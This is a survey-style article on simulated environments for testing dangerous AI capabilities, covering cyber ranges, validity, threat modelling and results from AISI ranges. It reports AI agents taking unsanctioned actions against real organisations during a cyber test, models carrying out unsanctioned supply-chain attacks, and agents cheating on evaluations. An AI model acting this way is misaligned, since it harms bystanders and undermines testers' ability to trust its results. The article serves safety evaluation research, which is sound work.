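# Simulated environments for testing AI systems in cyber operations, persuasion and biosecurity

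## What a simulated environment is and what it measures

A simulated environment for testing an AI system is an artificial setting in which the system takes actions, receives the results and is given a score. It may be a copy of a company network that the system tries to break into, a conversation with a program that plays a person, or a laboratory task that exists only on a computer. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers use these environments to study abilities that would do harm if used for real, namely breaking into computers, manipulating people and helping someone make a biological weapon. The practice borrows from older ones, chiefly the cyber ranges where security staff rehearse attack and defence on purpose-built networks, and the simulators engineers use to test robots and self-driving cars.

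Asking a language model questions and marking its answers is cheaper than testing it in a simulated environment. Most evaluations in 2023 were question-and-answer tests, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the work of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's cyber team largely skipped such tests and started with tasks that a model has to carry out. Marked answers show what a model knows, but a model that knows the textbook answer at each step may still fail to break into a network. An intrusion takes many steps, and most of them depend on what the previous step turned up. A password may work on one machine and fail on the next, or a promising route may go nowhere, and the attacker has to back out and try another. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers about how it would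 behave are also poor evidence of how it behaves when it has tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats systems that act as needing different test methods from ordinary models.

Testers also cannot test these capabilities in the real world. Breaking into a network without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries, a covert attempt to change strangers' votes would fail any ethics review, and work with dangerous pathogens could cause the kind of outbreak that the test is meant to help prevent.

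### The parts of an environment

The system tested in a simulated environment is usually an agent, which is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it acts over many steps. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. A score reflects the model and scaffold together, and it can change when only the test's presentation changes. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test.

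An environment has a state, a set of available actions, observations the agent receives, rules for how the state changes, and a scoring procedure. A small example is τ-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined it and other benchmarks for flaws. In one part of τ-bench, an agent staffs the service desk of an imaginary airline. The state is a database of customers, flights and bookings. The agent can look up, change or cancel a booking, or write to the customer.

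Suppose a customer wants to move a non-refundable ticket to the following day. The agent looks up the booking and receives an observation that includes the fare type. This lookup doesn't change the state. If the agent then orders the new flight, the environment's code rewrites the booking. That code is part of the rules of change, as is a second language model that plays the customer and may plead or argue. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. The airline's policy forbids this change, so the correct final database is the one the agent started with.

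Environments in the more dangerous domains have the same parts. A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) is a security puzzle in which the solver must find a hidden string on a vulnerable server. The state is everything stored and running on that server, the actions are typed commands, and scoring checks whether the string is right. According to Ghanem, the format's great attraction is that it is easy to score. A persuasion environment is more difficult because the most important part of the state is an opinion, which the agent cannot observe directly and the tester can learn only by asking.

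Tests of dangerous abilities also need a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits what the agent under test can reach. The word comes from computer security, where it means running an untrusted program with restricted permissions. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) extends it to the whole testing apparatus, which it divides into eight elements: the system, its environment, the boundary, the variables that testers control, the monitors, the means of intervention (resets, emergency stops), the stored evidence, and the residual risk. Residual risk covers whatever crosses the boundary despite the controls, and a description of an environment is incomplete without it.

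### From abstract simulation to live testing

Testers can make the setting more or less realistic. An abstract simulation replaces the real system with simplified rules. For example, a "machine" is a row in a table, and an "exploit" is a move that succeeds with a fixed probability. Emulation runs real software, such as operating systems on virtual machines. A controlled study gives human participants an artificial task under supervision, often after randomly assigning them to different conditions. Live testing uses the real target.

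| Setting | Realism | Cost | Safety | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulation | Low; the agent may exploit quirks of the program | Very low per run | High, since nothing real is within reach | Almost exact |
| Emulation | High for machines, lower for the people who use them | Heavy to build and maintain | As good as the sandbox | Good, though timing and connections vary |
| Controlled study with people | High for human behaviour, inside an artificial task | Recruitment, ethics review, weeks or months of work | Rests on consent and supervision | Statistical only; nobody can reset a participant |
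| Live testing | Complete | Unpredictable, because damage counts as a cost | Lowest | Poor, because real targets change |

Cyber researchers have the most experience with the environments in the first two rows. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) attributes the difference between a training environment and a real network partly to how the network, including its users and attackers, is imitated, and partly to how the designer has turned defence into a task with moves and rewards. Fidelity is how closely an environment reproduces the features of the real setting that affect the result. Training in low-fidelity environments takes fewer resources, but the agent risks learning artifacts of the simulator. Emulation reduces that risk but takes more labour. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) estimates that building an experimental environment from scratch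 takes a year or more, and the result is sometimes still too unrealistic for its agents to transfer to a real network.

Some researchers therefore combine simulation and emulation. In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), researchers recorded traces on an emulated network and automatically generated a simulator from them. Training in the simulator takes a fraction of the time. *NASimEmu* (2023) tested whether an agent's training in simulation transfers to an emulated network. The researchers trained an agent in an abstract simulator, then ran it on a network of ten virtual hosts on a single consumer-grade computer. In 17 steps, it scanned machines, broke into them, reached parts of the network behind a firewall and recovered the sensitive information. One difference from the simulator was that real connections sometimes fail, so a correct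 action can have no effect. This was a qualitative trial on one small network, so it shows that transfer can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

Persuasion and biology have no close counterpart to emulation because no virtual machine runs a human mind or a living cell. A tester who finds the abstract version too crude has to use real participants or a wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments), which raises cost and risk more than moving to emulation does in cyber testing.

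A test can also mix these categories. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that a real vehicle can drive among virtual traffic, so "simulated" may describe only part of an experiment. In 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models on a simulated range, but it also opened a live internet connection, which made part of the test real. OpenAI, whose model was among those tested, explains that the connection allowed agents to download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. The agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, but nobody had told them explicitly how they could and could not use the internet. AISI found that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total. The institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of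 discovering it.

More realism therefore matters only where it affects the conclusion. Singh and colleagues argue that a simulator's fidelity should always be judged against a particular claim, since a simulator with beautiful graphics may still get the physics of contact wrong. They also distinguish reproducibility from transfer. Fixed random seeds and stored software versions let another team obtain the same result, but that result may still not hold in the real world.

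### Capability, propensity and uplift

A tester can use the same environment, such as an emulated company network, to measure capability, propensity or uplift. Capability is what a system can do, and the tester can measure it by ordering an agent to break into the network and recording how far it gets. Propensity is how often a system does something when it is able to. To measure it, the tester gives the agent a legitimate job on the network, leaves a forbidden route open and counts how often the agent takes it. Uplift is how much more people achieve with an AI system than without it. To measure that, the tester has novices work on the network, half with the model and half without, and compares the two groups.

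Capability is the most familiar of these, and a failed run is weak evidence against it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having an ability) from performance (displaying it successfully). An agent may fail because it lacks the skill or because its scaffold, instructions, or limits on time and text held it back. Testers therefore remove obstacles, as AISI did when it switched off the classifiers, filters that block misuse, on OpenAI's model for the runs just described to see the underlying ability.

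A success, for its part, leaves propensity open. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, proof that a system can complete a task says little about when it will attempt it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. The standard model of test-taking makes the chance of success depend on ability θ and difficulty b:

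P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The constant a sets how sharply the odds change. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and it only rises from there. With a = 1 and ability two units above difficulty, it is about 88%. Propensities do not work like this, since too much of one can be as damaging as too little. A reckless investor and a paralysed one both lose money. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore let θ stand for the strength of a tendency and multiply two such curves, one rising past a lower limit l and the other falling past an upper limit u:

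P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The factor A scales the peak to 1. The resulting curve is hill-shaped, with an ideal band between the limits. As u goes to infinity, the second curve drops out, leaving the ordinary capability model. In their experiments on six families of models, a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone. The experiments tested mild traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, using easy multiple-choice questions. The method has not yet been shown to work for an agent deciding whether to attack a bystander's server.

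Safety testers mostly report the share of runs in which a behaviour occurred. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that such rates depend on the mix of situations and can confuse inclination with skill. Suppose one agent attempts a forbidden attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, while another attempts it in 5% of runs and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Both complete the attack in 4% of runs, but the first is more inclined to attack and less skilled, so they call for different precautions. Testers can tell them apart by counting attempts as well as completed attacks.

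Runs designed to measure capability can also reveal propensities by accident. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's incident, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To get rates, each count must be divided by the number of runs that model had, and even those rates would describe agents that had been told to attack something. Tests built to measure propensity provide better evidence, and AISI published one on September 28, 2026. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

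Measuring uplift requires human participants, or at least a defensible estimate of what people manage unaided. Uplift can be smaller than a model's capability suggests if novices can already complete the task with a search engine. It can also be larger, because a model that cannot finish the task may still help a novice past the one step where most give up. Ghanem describes human uplift studies, with participants who represent the threat actors of interest, as the statistically principled version of having an expert sit with a model and probe it. These studies are slow, and AISI's cyber team has cut back on randomised trials of phishing and fraud because it considers those risks well evidenced already. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists uplift studies with benchmarks and red teaming (adversarial probing) among the evaluations that providers can use under the EU's code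 of practice.

### Content, construct and criterion validity

Validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which these numbers mean what they appear to mean. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces the classical division into content, construct and criterion validity to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A test has content validity if its tasks cover the relevant subject matter, construct validity if its score reflects the intended ability, and criterion validity if its results agree with an independent measure of the real outcome. Usage varies, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats construct validity as the general category that includes the others.

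CTF exercises show how a test can lack content validity. According to Ghanem, the usual exercises run almost entirely on Linux servers, every machine can reach every other, false trails are rare, and hardly any exercises include the monitoring a defender would have in place. An agent could master all of them without ever having to move through a Windows network undetected, which is much of what attackers do when they target a company.

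The airline desk illustrates a failure of construct validity. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, and refusing leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes those tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, while a working agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The score was supposed to reflect a grasp of ticketing rules, which the empty agent lacked. Capable agents can also find such gaps themselves. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

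SWE-bench Verified illustrates a problem with criterion validity. Agents repair faults in real software, and a repair counts if it passes a set of prewritten tests, but the outcome that matters is whether the fault is gone. Earlier studies cited by Zhu and colleagues checked this separately and found that agents could pass without a correct repair on 5.2% of the tasks. Scores at the top of the leaderboard were so close that these errors made 24% of the first 50 places wrong. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of "outcome validity", by which they mean agreement between a passing result and actual success. In the older vocabulary, the repaired fault is the criterion, and the test score sometimes disagrees with it.

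Such checks are less common than they should be. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample covers language-model benchmarks in general, up to 2024, and only a small share of them test dangerous abilities.

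Criterion validity is also the hardest kind to establish for dangerous abilities, because the criterion would be the harm itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some problems may appear only in real-world use. Researchers therefore compare each setting with the next most realistic one they can safely run: an abstract network with an emulated one, simulated people with human participants, computer-based biology tasks with work at the bench. Agreement between two settings supports the less realistic test only as a guide to results in the more realistic one. The agent in *NASimEmu* coped with ten emulated hosts, but its success does not show whether those hosts resemble a company's network.

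## How a threat is turned into a test

The tester's intended conclusion determines whether ten emulated machines resemble a company's network closely enough. Designers therefore start with the harm that worries them, state it as a threat model, and break it into steps. They find the steps that stop real attackers, decide which features of the setting affect those steps, and build those features. They also write down what a pass or a fail would imply.

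### From a threat model to its hardest steps

A threat model is a description of who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, build theirs from an actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In their example, a person without technical training uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The actor determines the comparison, because the tester has to know what this person and a slightly more skilled one can each do with only a search engine, and then see whether the AI system closes the gap. The target determines what goes into the environment, such as a water plant's control hardware or an office full of laptops. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* similarly pairs romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and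 identity theft each with three kinds of offender, from a non-technical individual to an organised group.

Goemans and colleagues recommend first testing the threat models that require the least skill, since a system that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. This only works for known kinds of attack, so they rely on monitoring after release for those no one has thought of.

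*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks nine kinds of cyberattack into steps. In one of these attacks, moderately skilled criminals enter a small business through a program exposed to the internet, steal its files, encrypt the originals and demand money. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as getting in, moving between machines and taking data out. Murray and colleagues leave out an objective if failing at it would not ruin the attack. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends biology tasks that match individual steps on a pathway to harm.

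Most of these steps don't need a test, because attackers already manage them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for the ones that do. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical attacks. They then used incident records and expert estimates to find the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or knowledge, and chose 50 unpublished challenges aimed at those stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model long since overtaken, solved 11 of them. Its success rate was about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities and 40% on avoiding detection. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the detection challenges were easier partly because they required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, some of the difference reflects the form of the challenges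 rather than the difficulty of the attack stages.

Records of past attacks also show where humans get stuck, but AI systems may get stuck elsewhere. Ghanem points out that much of the work inside a network is extremely boring. This limits how many companies a human team can attack, but it may not limit an agent. AISI's ranges skip the first break-in and start the agent inside the network, because real attackers have many ways to get in.

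### Choosing what to reproduce

A feature of the real setting matters if changing it would change the result. A copy of an office network needs reused passwords if the attack depends on them, but it doesn't need working printers if no attack route runs through a printer. Ghanem gives the example of a PDF on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is arranged. Programs that generate ranges tend to leave out such connections because they assemble each range from a stock of separate vulnerabilities. A range built that way can't show whether an agent would benefit from careful reading.

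Only some claims about cyberattacks need to be tested with alerts. On a range without monitoring, an agent can scan every machine at full speed without consequence. On a company's network, the same scan may set off an alert, and a defender may then disconnect the machine the agent is using. A tester who wants to claim that an agent can take over a monitored company therefore needs to include alerts and someone or something that acts on them. A tester who only wants to claim that the agent can find a flaw in a particular program can leave them out. Testers can measure how much alerts and defenders matter by running the same attack with and without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) includes a condition without defenders, in which the attacking agent took over both networks, one of them with about 20 machines. That result provides a baseline for measuring the effect of a defence.

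In persuasion, one such feature is a person's freedom to leave. A paid participant or a simulated person usually stays for the whole planned conversation, but a stranger who receives an unwanted political message can close the window. Suppose a chatbot changes the minds of 10% of the people who stay for ten messages, but only 5% of strangers stay that long. If those who leave early are unmoved, the chatbot persuades 0.5% of the strangers it contacts, a twentieth of what the test suggests. The freedom to leave would change the result much less for a threat model about people who choose to talk to a companion chatbot every evening.

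The physical handling of samples plays a similar part in biology. A computer can check whether a system has designed DNA fragments that fit together, so testing that ability requires no samples. Testing whether a novice could carry out the procedure does require them, because a correct protocol still fails if someone contaminates a tube or leaves a reagent warm for too long. A written task can't reproduce these handling errors, however detailed it is.

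Every extra feature costs money and can break, so designers have good reason to build only the features that matter, but they may misjudge which ones do. A model may also detect that something is missing, infer that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case even cosmetic details affect the result.

### The arithmetic of a four-step pathway

Suppose a threat model has four necessary steps, and an agent succeeds at them in 90%, 80%, 50% and 70% of tests. If the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing all four is the product:

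0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.252

If the steps are not independent, the same four results are consistent with very different success rates for the whole pathway. Suppose the tester tried each step on the same 100 networks, and the agent failed the first step on 10 of them, the second on 20, the third on 50 and the fourth on 30. If some networks are well protected against every step, all the failures may occur on the 50 networks where the agent failed the third step. The agent then completes the pathway on the other 50, a rate of 0.5. This is the maximum, because the pathway cannot succeed more often than its weakest step. But the 110 failures could also be spread so that the agent fails at least one step on every network, which makes the rate 0.

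Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of passing each step given success at the one before. Multiplying these probabilities is valid even when the steps are related. A test can measure a conditional probability only if it starts the agent in the state it would have reached by itself. Starting with a working password and no alarms raised may make the next step easier than it would be for an agent that had set off alarms along the way. It may also make the step harder, since an agent that completed the earlier steps would have learned things about the network.

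Real attackers also retry failed steps. With three independent tries at the weakest step, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the pathway's success rate rises to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44. The gain disappears if every try fails for the same reason, such as when the target has already repaired the flaw. A second method also helps if the attacker can try both. If it works 40% of the time, independently of the first, the chance of passing the step is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the pathway succeeds about 35% of the time.

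How much persistence helps depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for agents that rarely succeed. Suppose a pathway has k steps, each with the same small chance of success p, and the attacker makes B attempts at single steps. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of completing the pathway is roughly Bpᵏ. If the attacker keeps every step gained, it is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!. With four steps, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the first formula gives 1 in 10 billion and the second about 4 in a million.

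Whether a failure erases an agent's progress affects how much reassurance a tester can take from an agent that fails every test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that failed all ten tests at each of four steps. If a failure erases all progress, the tester can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing all four steps within 169 attempts. If progress survives, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

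Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in a real campaign than it was in the tests, whatever happened in earlier steps. The tests cannot confirm this. Suppose 10% of targets run an outdated program that lets the agent through both steps of a two-step attack, and the agent fails both steps on all others. Testing each step on fresh targets would show a 10% success rate per step, which suggests 1% for the whole attack, but the true rate is 10%.

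Tests of single steps can therefore set an upper limit on the success rate of the whole sequence, once the tester has allowed for retries and alternative methods. Estimating the actual rate also requires an assumption about how the steps are related. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) avoids that assumption by estimating the success of only one of the six steps in its scenario of an attack on a large corporation, the development and deployment of malware. Meta's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews, relies on the upper limit. Meta first tests whether a model has all the capabilities a threat scenario requires, and goes further only if it does. The review recommends that Meta identify the individual steps more precisely. This is reasonable, because testing a capability that attackers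 don't need sets no limit on their success.

### Single steps and complete attacks

An end-to-end test has the agent attempt the complete pathway. It is more realistic than a set of single-step tests because the agent's mistakes affect later steps, and it has to carry information from one step to the next. It also costs much more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. It uses data from five runs, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

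With so few runs, the results are imprecise. In tests that AISI published in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 26% to 88%. A short test of one step can be run 100 times, and 60 successes would narrow the interval to about 50% to 70%.

Single-step tests also make failures easier to diagnose, because the tester can start the agent at any point in the attack. When an agent attempts a complete attack, milestones record how far it got, but if it stops at the fourth of nine, the last five go untested, and it might have managed them all.

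Testers can use graded hints to find where an agent gets stuck in a complete attack. The agent first attempts the attack without help, then repeats it with increasing help at the step where it gets stuck. The first hint might be to look for stored passwords, the second might name the machine to search, and the last might provide the password. Suppose the agent completes none of 20 runs without help, 1 of 20 with the first hint and 15 of 20 with the second. It can evidently extract the password and complete the later steps, but has difficulty working out where to look. If it fails even when given the password, it is also stuck on a later step, and the tester moves the hints there.

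AISI's cyber team has used an informal version, in which an expert steps in between the agent's actions to suggest things to try. Success with hints overstates what the agent can do alone, but it is still relevant to a threat model in which the criminal knows enough to give the same hints.

Evaluators can check the two kinds of test against each other. If the single-step results predict a 25% success rate but the agent completes half of a large number of end-to-end runs, success on one step is probably related to success on the others, or the agent is recovering from failures that the calculation treated as final.

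### What a pass or a fail implies

Testers should write down what each result would imply before the first run, so that they cannot fit the interpretation to the outcome. A pass shows that the system can do the task under the test's conditions. AISI described its early results for Mythos Preview as showing that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers explicitly directed it to and gave it access. Those results do not show whether it could do the same to a well-defended company. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that capability scores also leave out operational factors and the impact of an attack. Models have improved greatly since then, but a success rate still does not show how many criminals would use a system or how much damage they would do.

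A fail is harder to interpret than a pass, because the test itself may have held the agent back. AISI has found that raising the cap on computing power changes the capability it measures. A fail can also be due to chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 26% has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. In more than 20,000 tests in AISI's fraud evaluation, 88.5% of responses scored low on whether a criminal could use them directly, but many of those were refusals, and models with their safeguards removed gave substantially more help. The tests used only text, so they provide little evidence about scams that rely on a cloned voice.

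*Safety Cases* (2024) sets three conditions for arguing that a system can't cause a harm because it fails certain tasks. The tasks must be ones that any system capable of the harm could do, the system must fail them even after extra training on how to do them, and that training must reliably bring out whatever ability the system has. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure gives developers an incentive to choose tasks their systems will fail, which is a reason to have outsiders check the choice.

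Testers can allow for this asymmetry by controlling whether the environment is easier or harder than reality. To show that a system is safe, they should make the task easier than the real one, with no defenders, a large budget and plenty of hints. An agent that still fails a necessary step is unlikely to manage it in reality. To show that a system is dangerous, they should make the task at least as hard as the real one, so that success is evidence of real capability. A range with no alerts but a tight token budget is easier than reality in one respect and harder in another, so neither a pass nor a fail supports a firm conclusion.

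## How cyber ranges are built, and what models do in them

The first simulated networks for AI attackers were built for reinforcement learning programs, which are much simpler than language models and learn by trial and error which moves earn the most reward. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, released in 2021, represents a company network as a graph whose nodes are machines, each with a list of properties and planted weaknesses. The attacking program picks from a short menu of moves, such as exploiting a weakness or logging in to another machine with a password it has found. Australian defence researchers developed CybORG around the same time. It became the basis of public competitions in which contestants' programs defend a network and lose points for as long as an attacker controls its machines.

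Learning by trial and error takes many attempts, so each action has to run quickly and the set of possible actions has to stay small. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to divide cyber defence among several specialised agents, partly because each agent would have fewer actions to choose from and be easier to train. A language model can type any command, but an abstract simulator gives it little to work with because there are no documents to read or error messages to interpret. Ghanem considers many of the older ranges overfitted to the reinforcement learning systems of the early 2020s. Those ranges leave out the details that language-model agents tend to get stuck on.

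### Why AISI moved beyond capture the flag

Capture-the-flag challenges gave language models a real machine to attack. AISI commissioned its own challenges first and adapted public ones later. Competitors often publish their solutions to public challenges, so a model may have seen the answers during training. But the competitions also record how long human players took, which testers can use to measure difficulty. To get such times for its own challenges, AISI has to find people to attempt them.

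By July 2026, AISI had 96 of these short tasks, which it calls its narrow suite. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the easiest of the four levels as suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The hardest level typically requires ten or more years of experience.

Ghanem finds that CTFs run mostly on Linux, use flat networks, and have hardly any false leads or monitoring. All of these flaws remove work that a real attacker would have to do. A typical challenge has at most a handful of containers (lightweight isolated environments that share one operating system's core), and one quick scan reveals the whole layout. Without false leads, anything unusual the agent finds is probably part of the solution, so it never has to decide whether a discovery is worth pursuing.

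Defining success as finding a string causes two more problems. First, it treats an agent that failed at the last moment the same as one that did nothing. AISI dealt with this by adding checkpoints and using automatic graders to read the record of a run and summarise where the agent got stuck. Second, finding a string is a poor stand-in for doing damage. A thief also has to get the data out of the network, and a saboteur has to understand how a computer is connected to the machinery it controls.

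Ghanem attributes most of these flaws to habit, because people who write new challenges take inspiration from existing ones. A tester could add a monitor, some decoy machines and a different operating system to an ordinary CTF, but AISI decided that with so many changes it might as well build a network from scratch.

Testers now have another reason to move beyond CTFs, which can still show that a weaker model lacks a particular skill but can no longer separate the strongest models from one another. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the same model solved the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that each would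 take a human expert at least eight hours.

### Building a range step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent with access to one employee's laptop could steal a secret design from a small engineering firm. The designer starts with the machines. A dozen might be enough, including Windows laptops for the staff, a Linux web server, a file server, a backup server, a research server that holds the design, and a directory server that keeps the list of accounts and what each account is allowed to do. AISI uses virtual machines for this, because containers handle operating systems other than Linux badly.

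Next, the designer divides the network into segments and puts firewalls between them. In this firm, staff laptops can reach the file server but not the research server, which accepts connections only from the backup server and one administrator's workstation. An agent on a laptop can't see the research server, so it has to gain control of one of those two machines first. The firewall rules therefore largely determine the order of the attack.

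The accounts have to reflect how people at the firm work. An engineer can open project files, a technician can log in to every laptop to fix it, and the nightly backup program has its own account. Attackers inside a company network often advance by moving from accounts with few rights to accounts with more, so a range with only one all-powerful account would give an agent much less to do.

The designer then plants the weaknesses. In the example, these could be an out-of-date program on the file server, a folder that too many people can open and a password that the technician reuses. Each has to work reliably, and together they have to form at least one complete route. The designer also has to look for unintended routes. If the web server gives direct access to the research segment, an agent may skip most of the planned steps, and the number of steps it completes will no longer show how far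 it got.

Clues lead the agent from one weakness to the next. For example, a maintenance note on the file server might mention that the backup program copies the research designs every night. An agent that reads the note and draws the right conclusion will start looking for the backup account. The note has to agree with the rest of the range. If it gives the wrong machine name or describes a backup that never runs, the agent may waste hours on the designer's mistake and fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

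Real networks also contain many things that are useless to an attacker, so the designer adds a printer with its own settings page, years of routine documents and a forgotten test server whose stored passwords no longer work anywhere. An agent that spends a day on the test server has made a mistake that human attackers also make. According to Ghanem, ranges built to train people often leave such things out and restrict what the player can do, because they are meant to demonstrate a particular weakness.

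The agent's starting foothold determines which part of an attack the range tests. Here the agent controls one laptop and has an ordinary employee's password. If the agent steals the design, the tester learns what it can do once inside, but not whether it could have tricked the employee into giving up the password. AISI's early ranges had the same limit. Ghanem said they also did not test whether an agent could exploit the network's users after getting in.

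Finally, the designer needs an objective that a program can check. Copying the design to a machine outside the firm is a better objective than reading a string on the research server, because the agent must also get the file past the firewalls. In a range that simulates industrial equipment, the designer can emulate part of a controller (the small computer that operates a pump or valve) and check whether the agent changed what the controller does. The designer also sets intermediate milestones, such as gaining control of the file server.

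### Hand-built and generated ranges

A program can also assemble a range from a stock of parts. With 20 interchangeable weaknesses, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 ways to place five different ones in a row. Testers could give every run a new network, so a leaked solution would be of little use, and they could see how an agent's success varies across networks.

However, because their parts have to be interchangeable, generated ranges tend to lack clues that connect one machine to another. For example, the engineering firm's maintenance note makes sense only if the backup program, its account and the research server are all where the note implies. The large number of combinations also exaggerates the variety, since an agent that can exploit all 20 weaknesses has little to learn from more arrangements of them.

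Hand-built ranges can include such clues, but they take scarce skills and a lot of time. Ghanem says the skills are scarce because the people who could build good ranges are busy defending the real systems that the ranges would imitate, which he thinks is probably the right use of their time. AISI got help from SpecterOps, an American security company. In the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the institute credits it with expertise in designing and building the ranges behind AISI's research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that a later range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure.

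As a result, few ranges exist. In May 2026, AISI had two, so it left them out of its estimates of how quickly cyber capabilities were growing and used the narrow suite. Two months later, it still treated comparisons based on ranges as weaker evidence because they came from a smaller set. Running an agent more times on the same range doesn't solve this problem. A hundred runs would give a precise success rate for that network, but another network might contain an obstacle that stops the agent every time.

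Designers could write the central route by hand and automatically generate the surroundings, such as employees' names, routine documents and idle machines. This would make a memorised solution less useful and keep the clues coherent. It would do less to show whether an agent can cope with a different kind of network, because every version would have the same route.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

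AISI built The Last Ones as its first step towards measuring complete attacks. The range has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate segments of the network), and its planned route has the 32 steps described earlier. The Decoder reports that the nine milestones run from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. Because this is an estimate, a model that completes the range has not necessarily beaten a person who took 20 hours.

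AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has an office part with ordinary computers and an industrial part with the technology that runs physical equipment.

| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean of 16 of 32 steps, never completed | Not completed |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts, mean of 22 steps | Not completed |
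| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | No completion reported |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No completion reported |

Mythos Preview's results in April varied widely between runs. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16 over all its runs. Most of the difference between the two models' averages came from the three runs that Mythos Preview completed. The step count also gives every step equal weight, although taking over a server may be far harder than reading a file.

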